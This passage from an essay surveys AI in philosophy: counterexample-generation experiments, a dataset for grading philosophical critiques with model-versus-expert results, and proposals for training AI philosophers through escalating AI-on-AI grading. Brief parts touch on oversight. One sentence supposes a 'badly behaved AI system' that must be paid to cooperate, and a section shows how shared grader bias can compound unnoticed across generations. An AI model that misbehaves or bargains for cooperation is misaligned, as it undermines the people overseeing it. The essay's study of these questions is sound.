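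Drucker and Mahowald ran two versions of the experiment. In the first, each step went at random to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. These chains lasted 50 rounds each, for a total of 6,000 rounds of attack and repair. In the second, Claude Opus 4.5 did both the attacking and the repairing, in chains of ten rounds that totaled 1,200 rounds. In half of the chains, the models could see all earlier counterexamples and repairs, but this made almost no difference. Opus also served as the judge, and in its own chains it rated 35% of the counterexamples valid with the history and 36% without it.

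The chain for "game" began with the definition "A game is an activity done for fun." The model's counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself. Poker is still a game, so the definition is too narrow, and all five human raters agreed with Opus that the counterexample works. A later counterexample in the "game" chains described children playing make-believe without fixed rules. Opus accepted it, arguing that psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all call this playing a game. Four of the five humans thought make-believe without rules isn't a game, and the fifth found it plausible that it is.

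Five human raters (Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students) assessed 60 counterexamples from rounds 1, 3 and 5 of the Opus chains, without knowing which round each came from. On average they judged 32% valid, while Opus judged 60% of the same cases valid. Opus accepted far too many, at least by the standards of these five people.

Over 50 rounds, the average definition in the mixed chains grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's ratings of accuracy rose a little in the first two rounds and then levelled off, while its ratings of conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. The share of counterexamples that it judged valid fell from 48% to 9%. Some of that fall is a good sign, because a perfect definition has no counterexamples and the models had to propose one every round. But the definitions had stopped improving long before the end. The models were mostly revising them to handle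 invalid counterexamples, and the revisions turned into lists of special cases.

Philosophers have done better with the same concept. Ludwig Wittgenstein used games as his example of things that have overlapping resemblances but no common feature. Bernard Suits replied in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". This covers the unhappy poker player, who accepts rules that make it harder to win the money. Suits found a different feature that very different games share, and stated it in seven words, instead of adding an exception for professionals. Philosophers still dispute his definition, but the models rarely managed this kind of repair.

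### How far the model agrees with people

The human raters often disagreed with one another, so disagreement with Opus isn't automatically a sign that Opus was wrong. Drucker and Mahowald measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement two people would reach by luck. If p is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, then:

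κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater accepts a counterexample. Two people who each accept 32% at random would both accept 0.32 × 0.32 of the counterexamples and both reject 0.68 × 0.68, so they would agree on about 56%. If a person accepted 32% at random and a model accepted 60% at random, they would agree on 0.32 × 0.60 + 0.68 × 0.40, or about 46%.

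| | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans (10 pairs) | 57–78%, average 68% | 0.10–0.38, average 0.27 |
| One human and Opus (5 pairs) | 57–72%, average 64% | 0.23–0.46, average 0.33 |
| Majority of humans and Opus | 68% | 0.42 |

Two humans agreed slightly more often than a human and Opus did, but chance alone would also make them agree more often, so their average kappa is lower (0.27 versus 0.33). For example, if a human and Opus agree on 64% of cases and would agree on 46% by chance, their kappa is (0.64 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or about 0.33. With 60 cases and five raters, the difference is too small to mean much, so by this measure Opus agrees with a typical philosopher about as well as another philosopher does.

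Opus had a respectable kappa but was not a good judge, mainly because it accepted counterexamples too readily. Kappa's correction for chance allows for how readily each rater accepts counterexamples, so a rater with this fault can still score well. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between a human and Opus, Opus accepted the counterexample and the human rejected it. Opus accepted 36 of the 60 counterexamples, and the humans rejected these slightly more than half the time. It rejected the other 24, and the humans agreed 90% of the time. A philosopher could therefore reasonably let Opus throw out weak counterexamples, but she would have to check the ones it kept.

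The study had no human group playing the same game. Philosophers have improved their definitions over decades, but nobody knows whether they would do better than the models in 50 quick rounds, or whether their definitions would also get longer without becoming more accurate. Drucker and Mahowald acknowledge this gap. They also used models that developers have since replaced, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. Opus 4.5 produced a higher share of valid counterexamples than the mixed group, so newer models might do better still.

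The chains also ran without a person involved. Clay and Ontiveros want a philosopher to discard bad suggestions and stop when the tool has nothing more to offer, but these chains kept going regardless. The first few rounds look more useful if a philosopher is there to filter them. About a third of Opus's early counterexamples satisfied the human raters, who often needed only a moment to decide. One rater wrote "lol cleverly includes bread bowl" about a counterexample to a definition of "sandwich". A philosopher who can sort good cases from bad that quickly might gain a lot from a list of thirty.

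### What working philosophers object to

In a survey of more than 1,000 researchers by the publisher Springer Nature and TBI Communications, 69% used AI at least occasionally in research or publishing (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl 2026). The survey covered researchers in general, and philosophers may differ. The 75 comments on the PhilLit post include both enthusiasm and deep hostility. Blog commenters aren't a representative sample, but several of their arguments deserve an answer.

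Programs can now catch invented sources fairly well by checking whether a paper exists. But a reliable bibliography makes it easier to cite papers one hasn't read. Himmelreich answered that after a month or two with the tool he was reading more than before. The effect probably depends on the person. Someone who wants to understand a debate will use the bibliography to choose what to read, while someone who wants to satisfy a referee may read only the summary.

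Another complaint is that AI makes philosophical writing dull and uniform. The philosophers whom Ye and colleagues interviewed found the models bland, and a commenter on the PhilLit post refuses to referee papers written by chatbots. Uniform objections would be worse than uniform prose, because if thousands of philosophers ask the same few models what is wrong with their arguments, they may all prepare for the same criticisms and overlook the same mistakes. Himmelreich and Meyer avoid the prose problem by telling users not to put PhilLit's text in their papers. They also suggest directing PhilLit toward neglected topics and traditions, which could make the objections more varied if users do so.

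Journals face the problem with both referees and authors. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* (April 2026) reported that referees appeared to be using AI without permission, after a doctoral student described the reviews of a rejected paper. Some philosophers want authors to disclose any use of AI. One anonymous commenter on the PhilLit post answered that disclosure would ruin an author's chances, because so many editors and referees are hostile. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argued that disclosure could help people learn from one another's methods. He added that he had yet to see good philosophy that would have been significantly worse without AI. His remark is a fair challenge to Clay and Ontiveros, whose argument implies that such examples should become common.

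Philosophers also fear that students will not learn research skills. Daniel Weltman warned that people who pay for literature reviews will never learn to write their own, and will be helpless if prices rise. He also thinks they will miss out on professional friendships that start with asking someone what to read. Another commenter replied that literacy has the same effect, because people who can write things down get less practice at memorising. Plato has Socrates make this complaint about writing in the *Phaedrus*, but few philosophers would now give up books to improve their memories.

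The comparison with writing is weaker for students than for experienced philosophers. Unlike a book, an assistant can reconstruct an argument for a student or decide whether a counterexample works. Students learn to do these things by doing them badly at first, and an assistant can let them skip that practice. An experienced philosopher has already rejected hundreds of bad counterexamples, so she can notice when Opus accepts one. If her students never acquire that skill, eventually nobody will be able to make the judgements that the tools are supposed to leave to people. A department could let researchers use the tools freely and still have beginners work without them, as schools do with calculators.

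### Whether understanding can be handed over

The deepest objection would apply even to a tool that never made a mistake. Alexei Kazakov, commenting on the PhilLit post, asked why a philosopher would want a machine to read philosophy for her, when no novelist would want one to read novels for him. On this view, the aim of philosophy is for people to understand something, which nobody else can do for them. Alison Hills made a related point about ethics in 2009. Someone who learns from a reliable adviser that eating meat is wrong may know this, but she doesn't understand why until she can explain it and draw similar conclusions herself.

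David Wallace replied that philosophers disagree about the point of their research. If the point is to make the researcher a better person, AI is no help, but if it is to increase what people collectively understand, we should judge AI by its results. He suggested testing the objection by replacing philosophy with a science and seeing whether it still sounds plausible. Nobody thinks cancer researchers should avoid a useful tool because they would miss the experience of finding the cure themselves.

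Another commenter called this a false choice, because people can't increase collective understanding without also working to become better people, for example by growing in intellectual virtue. Clay and Ontiveros could accept that, since they allow that understanding may be part of what makes philosophical progress valuable, and they intend their tools to help philosophers think. If a program finds an objection and a philosopher works out whether it succeeds, she has done the part that produces understanding. Chappell divides his own work in a similar way. He loves writing and arguing about philosophy but not searching the literature, and would happily hand over the search to spend more time on the rest. But the boundary between searching and thinking isn't always clear. The philosophers in Ye and colleagues' study often got their ideas while reading, so someone who reads only what a program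 selects may miss a passage that would have given her an idea.

Philosophy also differs from cancer research in how its answers can be checked. Doctors can use a drug without knowing why it works, because a clinical trial can show that it does. The only way to check an answer about free will or consciousness is to follow the argument and judge its premises. Philosophers therefore need to understand the argument even if they care only about the result, and so do AI safety researchers who want a conclusion they can act on.

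## Grading arguments instead of conclusions

A philosophy teacher can grade an essay on free will without knowing whether people have free will. She checks whether the objections address the view they are meant to attack and how much damage they do. A colleague who disagrees with her about free will might still give the essay a similar grade. Cooper and colleagues want to use judgements like these in place of the answer key that conceptual questions lack. Their proposal rests on these theses:

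- It is possible to evaluate arguments about conceptual topics.
- On philosophical issues, evaluating arguments is "less contentious and subjective" than evaluating bottom-line conclusions.
- An argument is easier to evaluate in the context of existing arguments, claims and theories.
- It is sometimes easier to evaluate one aspect of an argument, such as how central it is to an issue, than the argument as a whole.
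- Evaluating arguments helps people make progress on the conclusions.

Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being. Bob could reply with the trolley cases, or point out that utilitarianism gives no clear guidance in an infinite universe, where the total may be infinite whatever anyone does. Both replies are sensible if Alice hasn't addressed them. The trolley objection is more central but relies on intuitions she may not share. The infinity objection is harder to dispute, but nearly irrelevant if she limits her theory to finite cases. People can agree on the strengths and weaknesses of these objections without agreeing about utilitarianism.

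Cooper and colleagues find it hard to justify the theses theoretically, so they appeal to experience. They observe, correctly, that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but that both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important, and that textbooks mostly teach arguments. However, it is easier to agree that an argument is important than that it works. For example, physicalists also teach the zombie argument, though most of them think it fails.

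### The dataset and its rubric

Researchers had collected ratings of arguments before. In 2016 Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych published an early dataset ranking arguments by how convincing they were. IBM produced several more around 2020 for Project Debater, its debating system. Each item in these datasets had a claim and an argument of a sentence or two, and crowd workers gave the argument a single rating or compared it with another. Other researchers transcribed competitive debates and added the judges' scores, although one such collection, VivesDebate, covers only whether surrogacy should be legal. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a range of argumentation tasks and analysed how much model size, worked examples and reasoning steps contribute to performance.

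Cooper and colleagues' dataset is closer to philosophy. Their paper is dated September 2025, and they posted it in July 2026. Each item pairs a position text, which can be a single claim or a long essay, with a critique that tries to refute it. The dataset has 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings. The topics include ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Many of the positions come from books, blogs and students' coursework. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques, and the researchers chose some of these because their best judge models disagreed about them.

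Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | how far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | what proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | how well a careful reader can work out what it means |
| Dead weight | what proportion of it adds nothing to the argument |
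| Single issue | whether it sticks to one point |
| Overall | how good it is, starting from strength × centrality |

The first two scores, centrality and strength, have precise meanings. Suppose that under some position X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and either would be enough for Z. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. If X were false, that chance would fall by a third, to 50%, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique makes X half as likely as before, its strength is 0.5. The product of the two scores is 1/6, which matches the proportional fall in the chance of Z, from 75% to 62.5%.

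Under the rubric, a critique also gets no credit for strength if it says only that most philosophers reject the position. It gets little or no credit for a point that is "priced in", meaning that anyone who would write the position obviously knows it already. If a position is ambiguous, the rater mainly considers the plausible reading on which the critique does worst.

The product of centrality and strength matters because raters often divide the credit between the two differently. For example, one position is that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is good partly because voters can be honest without thinking strategically. One critique is that a voter who likes A and B almost equally and hates C should vote only for A if she is sure that C will lose, so she has to think strategically. One rater gave this critique 0.34 for centrality and 0.94 for strength,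 while another gave it 0.50 and 0.55. The products are much closer, at 0.32 and 0.28.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

David Hume is famous for the claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is", that is, a moral conclusion from purely descriptive premises. One position in the dataset claims to do so:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
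3. Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid. Its supposed author adds that both premises are descriptive, because one is about what a person believes and the other is about whether her beliefs are true.

One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". This is a bad critique, because someone who thinks morality is nonsense could still accept that Aunt Dahlia has this belief. A better critique is that, for the argument to work, premise 2 has to imply a moral claim, namely that if Aunt Dahlia believes someone ought to do something, then he ought to do it. The table shows scores from three human raters for both critiques, and from Claude Opus 4 for the bad one.

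| | Bad critique, humans | Bad critique, Opus 4 | Good critique, humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

Opus 4 correctly stated that premise 1 only describes what someone believes. The objection fails for this reason, but Opus 4 still concluded that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and called the critique "devastating". Cooper and colleagues describe this as one of the model's largest mistakes in the dataset, but fairly typical in that the model reached the wrong verdict with little reasoning. Showing models a few rated examples first made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these mistakes.

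The human scores are open to question too. Both critiques begin by saying that the argument is valid but does not bridge the gap. The raters counted those statements as correct in the good critique, so a correctness score of 0 for the bad one is hard to reconcile with the rubric. A defender of the position could reply that premise 2 has moral consequences only if Aunt Dahlia has moral beliefs, which is not part of the premise. Philosophers have long argued about how to classify sentences like premise 2, so giving the good critique a strength of 1 is a philosophical judgement, though the raters may well be right that it succeeds.

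### Comparing models with the raters

Cooper and colleagues measure a model's errors in two ways. The weighted pairwise ranking error rate uses only the overall scores. It takes two critiques, i and j, of the same position, where the human score h is higher for i:

- If the model also scores i higher, the loss is 0.
- If the model scores them equally, the loss is (hᵢ − hⱼ)/2.
- If the model scores j higher, the loss is hᵢ − hⱼ.

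The overall loss averages the losses over all pairs for each position, and then over all positions. For example, suppose a human scores three critiques 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and a model scores them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2. The model misorders only the first pair, so its loss is (0.5 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 0.17. Random guessing would get each pair wrong half the time, for an expected loss of (0.25 + 0.4 + 0.15)/3, or about 0.27.

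This measure ignores how high the scores are. Opus 4 could give the bad Aunt Dahlia critique 0.9 without being penalized on that pair, as long as it scored the good one higher. This has an advantage, because a model that understood nothing could do well on some simpler measures by giving every critique the same score. Only a few leading models had a lower mean squared error on the overall score than a program that always gives the dataset's average score, a little over 0.3.

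The other measure is a weighted sum of the differences on each dimension:

0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the absolute difference between the model's score and the human's. If the human scores a critique below 0.5 for clarity, only clarity and overall count, with equal weight. On the bad Aunt Dahlia critique, Opus 4 differs from Emery Cooper, the main rater, by 0.9 on overall, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, so its loss is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73. Caspar Oesterheld differs from her only on correctness, by 0.2, so his loss is 0.02.

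The ranking losses, measured against Cooper's ratings on 856 pairs of critiques, include:

| Judge | Ranking loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random guessing | 0.173 |

The uncertainty is about ±0.02, so the order of the top few models means little. Still, models that do better on other tests usually do better here, although extended reasoning before answering made little consistent difference. GPT-5's loss is a little under half that of random guessing.

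Without a comparison to people, it's hard to know how good that is. Three other raters had scored some of the same critiques as Cooper, so the researchers could use the weighted-sum measure to compare them with GPT-5:

| Rater | Critiques | Rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

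All three predicted Cooper's first ratings better than GPT-5 did. GPT-5's loss on Oesterheld's critiques was about 50% higher than his. Cooper and colleagues conclude that in 2025 the best models were only beginning to approach expert performance.

### How far the raters agreed

To test agreement more closely, Cooper and colleagues took a random sample of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner rated all of them, Lukas Gloor rated the first 43, and Lukas Finnveden the first 23. They rated the critiques without seeing each other's ratings. Cooper didn't know which critiques belonged to the test, though the others usually did. The raters then spent seven to eight hours discussing their disagreements in two meetings, and continued the discussion in writing. Their instructions were to change a rating only because of the arguments, not merely because others disagreed.

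On the weighted-sum measure, the raters' first scores differed from the final group average by 0.081 to 0.127, depending on the rater. After the discussion, their scores differed by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's differed by 0.169. This comparison slightly favors the humans, because each rater's final scores are part of the average and GPT-5's are not. On the critiques that all six raters scored, the first scores of the rater furthest from the average were off by 0.149, almost as much as GPT-5's 0.153, though these figures are very uncertain.

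Some of the disagreement came from carelessness. Before the discussion, Cooper rechecked most of her ratings in the sample, and her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She had the judge models' verdicts but felt they helped much less than looking again. Raters had also guessed badly at what share of a critique's statements was true, which was easy to fix. Other large disagreements were about how to read a text or how much detail a critique needs to refute a position.

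In most of these cases, discussion reduced the gap between any two raters to 0.3 or less. Three large disagreements remained:

- In one, raters read the text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible.
- Another was about an intuition. The position is that lack of money doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removes them soon after birth, and finds it odd to call only the latter unfree to walk. The overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78.
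- The last was about what is priced in. The position is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique says that people have a right to choose where they live. The overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, because the raters disagreed about how far someone who proposes forced relocation has already taken this into account.

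In one example from the discussions, raters with opposite views about whether a critique's conclusion was correct largely agreed about how strong the critique was, which is the kind of agreement the proposal needs.

### Whether other experts would agree

One such example is weak evidence that arguments are easier to agree on than conclusions. The raters scored only critiques, and a direct comparison would have required them to score the conclusions too. Some of their agreement may also come from critiques that nearly anyone would reject.

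The choice of raters is a bigger problem. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and most of them have no other rating. The people who checked her work were not independent, since four of the six raters co-wrote the paper. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the group's announcement of an early release, the announcement's author built the dataset with Cooper and Oesterheld. People who work together may share assumptions about what makes an argument good. A stronger test would have physicalists and their opponents rate objections to the zombie argument, then check whether scores differ more between the two sides than within each.

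The Counterexample Game gives some reason to expect less agreement elsewhere. Judging a counterexample is also a way of grading an argument, and Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students agreed only modestly better than chance. They gave yes-or-no verdicts, often quickly, while Cooper's group spent about 5 to 15 minutes on even a short critique. The two results are compatible if careful rating produces more agreement than quick rating. But careful rating is slow, so a dataset of this quality is hard to make much larger.

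A rater's view of the conclusion can also affect her scores. According to one position, choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique of this position relies on the "person-affecting" view that an act is wrong only if it is bad for someone. The deaf child would otherwise not have existed, so on this view the choice may wrong nobody. Many people find the view intuitive, but there are well-known arguments against it. A rater who considers those arguments will give the critique a lower score, and she is then partly judging whether the view is true. Cooper and colleagues tried to strike a balance but didn't always agree on where it should be. If a position depends entirely on whether God exists, a critique that simply denies that God exists forces the rater to take a side. The researchers found that such cases caused much less disagreement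 than interpretation did, but concede that other raters might produce different results.

Their experience supports the thesis about context, because many disputes about what had already been taken into account, or what background knowledge to assume, arose when a short text left these things out. But the same experience counts against their example of an aspect that is easier to judge separately. Raters were so unsure how to divide credit between centrality and strength that they stopped trying to resolve disagreements about either one alone.

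### Judging by style

A judge model might also predict the ratings by recognising a critique's writing style, without following the argument. Critiques by language models in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. The raters didn't see where a critique came from, except in some early ratings, but they could often tell.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment that is relevant to this worry. The experimenters trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a medium-sized model, to predict the expert ratings and tested it on critiques it hadn't seen. The table covers critiques in one test set that the expert scored at 0.1 or below.

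| Author of the critique | Number | Untrained model's average score | Scored 0.9 or above before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained model graded far too generously, as Opus did when judging counterexamples, especially when the text was by other models. Part of that difference may come from Cooper's group having selected critiques that earlier judges got wrong.

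The trained model kept its advantage over the untrained one when the experimenters reworded the critiques, so the benefit doesn't come only from recognising particular wording. Reworded critiques may still have about the same length and structure, however, and the experimenters acknowledge that the model could be using cues that survive rewording. With Mandarin translations, the trained model did worse than the untrained one in two of five tests, though a longer training run on one of the five greatly improved its results in both languages.

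### Newer models and a reuse of the data

The same experiment included a small preliminary test of models newer than GPT-5, in which Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking loss of 0.050 and Qwen 3.6-27B had a loss of 0.100 before training. Opus 4.8's loss is well below GPT-5's 0.080, but the tests didn't use the same critiques, so the comparison is rough.

The dataset, now called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), has also grown. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Cooper still rated all but 16 of the critiques. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, the score is now 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average. The researchers expect even an ideal judge to score only about 85, because human ratings contain errors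 that nobody could predict.

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on Cooper and colleagues' combined index, at 73.6. LMCA makes up only 60% of that index, and the rest comes from a test of logical consistency and a test of decision theory, so the score doesn't measure argument grading alone. On LMCA itself, the best models were still well below the estimated ceiling. The researchers loosely expect models to begin reaching it about a year later. At that point a model would predict the experts' ratings about as well as the noise in those ratings allows, but it could still share the experts' mistakes.

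Other researchers have used the dataset to look for side effects of training. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to prefer modest, reliable payoffs to risky large ones, hoping that people could then pay a badly behaved AI system to cooperate. To check whether this training had damaged the models' conceptual reasoning, they had the models rate critiques before and after it, and found little change.

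Dhoot and colleagues compared each model with the version that hadn't had this training, which is a sensible way to check whether it did harm. But their scores shouldn't be compared with the 2025 ranking, because a model's loss depends on which critiques and measure the researchers use. GPT-5's loss, for example, was 0.080 on one measure and about 0.21 on the other.

### From graded arguments to conclusions

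Nobody has yet tested whether grading arguments helps people reach better conclusions. Cooper and colleagues support the idea that it does only by observing that people usually construct and consider arguments in order to reach conclusions. That is a good reason to think arguments matter, but a list of grades doesn't include a rule for combining them. If experts agree on a grade of 0.6 for both the footbridge objection to consequentialism and a different objection to deontology, those grades favour neither theory.

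Grading more objections to a position doesn't settle whether it is true. The rubric scores each critique by how far it should move someone who found the position compelling and hadn't yet thought of any objections, so the scores can't simply be added up. Two objections may rely on the same intuition, in which case anyone moved by one has already allowed for most of the other. A good reply may also defeat several objections at once. Even a perfect refutation of the zombie argument would leave open whether physicalism is true.

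A more modest use of the ratings is to help grade new arguments. Cooper and colleagues have one model write a new critique of a position that already has, say, three rated critiques. They then give a second model the rubric and the rated critiques, and have it grade the new one. They say this gives fairly accurate ratings, but they haven't yet made it part of the index. For it to work, the grading model must detect when a confidently worded objection attacks the wrong premise, which Opus 4 failed to do with Aunt Dahlia.

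## Proposals for training AI systems to do philosophy well

Developers could also use graded arguments to train AI systems to do philosophy themselves. Some writers think these systems could become better philosophers than people. Matthew Adelstein made a detailed case for this in 2026 as a visiting scholar at Forethought, which researches how the world should handle very rapid progress in AI. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, he estimates, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

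Adelstein's 60% is best read as a statement of how confident he feels, since he doesn't calculate it from anything. It is not the chance that anyone will build such systems or that a particular training method would work, and it isn't tied to a date. He separately claims that AI systems that miss the right answers would probably still get closer to them than people do.

In an earlier essay, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), he argues that people should eventually let these systems make most high-stakes decisions, not just give advice, because the value of the future depends on moral questions that philosophers haven't settled. One is whether adding a person whose life is slightly worth living always makes the world better. If it does, the best future might contain enormous numbers of such people. On a rival theory, that future could be worse than one with nobody in it.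 A wrong answer could affect everyone if these systems act on it, whereas a philosopher can ignore a bad suggestion from an assistant.

### Why AI systems might do better than people

Philosophy requires few experiments, so an AI system could work on it without waiting for a laboratory. As Adelstein says, this is a reason to expect fast progress, but not correct answers. A commenter on Adelstein's essay at Forethought disagreed that it is even a reason to expect fast progress. Adelstein had argued that we can know some things we cannot check, such as that stars continue to exist after they recede beyond the observable universe. The commenter replied that people believe this because of physics, which rests on many observations, and that ethics also advances through contact with the world. If so, a system that only thinks would soon run short of material.

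Adelstein's main argument is that people already know many things they can't verify. They know that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with false signs of age, and philosophers have worked out that some once-respected theories are false. Evolution selected for having descendants, not for correct views about such matters, and people later used the resulting intelligence to do philosophy. Developers can aim at philosophical competence directly, so Adelstein expects them to eventually do better than evolution did by accident.

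The trouble with this comparison is that developers can aim directly only at what they can measure, which in philosophy is usually whether graders approve of an answer. Adelstein's examples also differ in how much they prove. Hardly anyone doubts that the universe is old, but he also claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. In this puzzle, researchers wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if tails, erase her memory of the first waking, and ask her each time how likely it is that the coin landed heads. He thinks the answer is one third, while other philosophers say one half, so whoever is right, many able people have reasoned carefully and reached the wrong answer.

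Someone could object that people know moral truths only because those truths depend on human attitudes, for example on what people would value after ideal reflection. Adelstein answers that this wouldn't explain how anyone could know whether God exists. He adds that if morality does depend on human attitudes, AI systems will have an easier job, because they can study what people would care about in various circumstances. This is optimistic, because no one has observed what people value after ideal reflection.

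His last reason for hope is that advanced AI would supply a huge amount of cheap intellectual work, some of which could help invent better training schemes. He concedes that a reliable scheme may be impossible, or that inventing one may already require the ability to answer questions whose answers can't be checked.

### Whether philosophy requires feelings

People base some philosophical judgements on experience. Having a bad toothache, for example, gives someone a reason to think pain is bad without needing an argument. An AI system without consciousness might lack that reason, along with whatever people learn about consciousness from being conscious. It could then repeat the premises of the zombie argument without being able to judge them.

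Adelstein takes this objection seriously but has two replies. The first is that AI systems are trained on human writing, so they will probably pick up human intuitions. Current models' answers already reflect the intuition that pointless intense pain is bad. The second is that if answering some questions requires consciousness, developers should build conscious AI systems and give them those questions.

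The first reply is strongest for judgements that people have written down many times. Philosophers also need judgements about new cases, which a system could reach only by extending the pattern in the written ones. Someone born blind can learn that ripe tomatoes are red, but she can't tell the colour of an unfamiliar fruit by touching it. In the Counterexample Game, models could sometimes extend concepts such as game and sandwich, but understanding these concepts doesn't obviously require feelings, so the result is little evidence that models could do the same for pain.

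The second reply requires developers to know which AI systems are conscious, which is one of the questions they would want help with. Adelstein says that even people who think consciousness depends on what a mind is made of normally accept that the right kind of digital mind could have it. Searle, though, denied that running a program could be enough for consciousness. There is also a moral problem, because if a system has to feel pain to understand why pain is bad, its developers would have to make it suffer.

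### Competence that comes with general intelligence

Adelstein rates current models above most undergraduates in philosophy but below doctoral students. At a minimum, he expects future versions to be better than the best philosophers at making distinctions and finding objections, but with no special ability to settle disputes. They might disagree with one another as much as people do. He thinks such systems would still make more sensible decisions than people do, though they would probably miss most of what the future could offer.

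A more hopeful possibility is that philosophical competence comes with general intelligence. As developers made systems better at mathematics, science and planning, the same abilities would lead the systems to philosophical truths. Developers could speed this up by training models out of sloppy answers and designing tests of philosophical skill, but they wouldn't need a special method. This depends on whether philosophy draws on the same abilities as the other subjects. Humans are one precedent, since they acquired their philosophical ability as a by-product of evolution.

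Models that were stronger overall usually did better at grading arguments, which fits this picture to some extent, but a model can match human ratings without being right about free will.

Adelstein himself worries that reasoning may only make a person's beliefs more coherent. In that case, someone who starts with the wrong intuitions could remove every contradiction and still be wrong, as could the simulated people in Freivogel's study. Adelstein says he is unsure whether reasoning is limited in this way.

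### The escalating ladder

Adelstein's second proposal makes AI systems into one another's teachers:

1. Human philosophers design tests and grade AI systems on how well they reason.
2. Developers use the grades to train systems that are somewhat better at philosophy than most philosophers.
3. Those systems grade the next generation, and developers train it on their grades.
4. Each generation then grades its successor, for as long as the grading remains reliable.

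The graders are supposed to judge skill regardless of whether they agree with the conclusion. The procedure resembles scalable oversight, a family of methods in which AI systems help people supervise work that they could not judge alone. It depends on people and AI systems being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Adelstein finds this plausible because it is easier to see that the leading moral philosopher Derek Parfit did excellent work than to match it. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought's podcast, doubts that such repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

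Even graders who can recognise better work may have a slight bias. If they are too generous to every essay, little harm follows, because training depends on which essays do better than others. A preference for one conclusion is more serious. Suppose that answers A and B to some moral question have equally good arguments, and the first AI system defends each in half of its essays. The graders keep 55% of the essays for A and 45% of the equally good essays for B. Training then makes the next system defend each answer as often as it appears among the essays that the graders kept. If every generation of graders has the same preference, the ratio of A essays to B essays grows by a factor of 55/45 at each rung. After n rungs it is:

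(55/45)ⁿ

| Rungs | Share of essays that defend A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

A philosopher who read 100 essays from the first rung couldn't reliably tell 55% from 50%. By the tenth rung the change would be obvious, but she still wouldn't know it was a mistake, because unbiased graders could produce the same table if the arguments for A were slightly better.

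Each generation learns from the grades of the one before, so it would probably inherit some of the same preferences. A shared bias would do more damage than biases that differed between generations, because those would partly cancel. Telling graders to ignore the conclusion may not be enough to prevent the bias, as Cooper's group found with human raters. Adelstein and Moorhouse also discussed how selection against moral conclusions that people find weird could lock in something mediocre. If the right answer is weird, a preference for familiar answers would lead successive generations away from it.

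Adelstein suggests training several lines of AI philosophers separately and trusting the conclusions on which they converge. This could expose biases found in only one line, but all the lines could still share biases from the human philosophers who graded their first stage. He also concedes that the lines might never converge, because an ideal Kantian may be no better or worse a philosopher than an ideal utilitarian.

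### Shulman's plan

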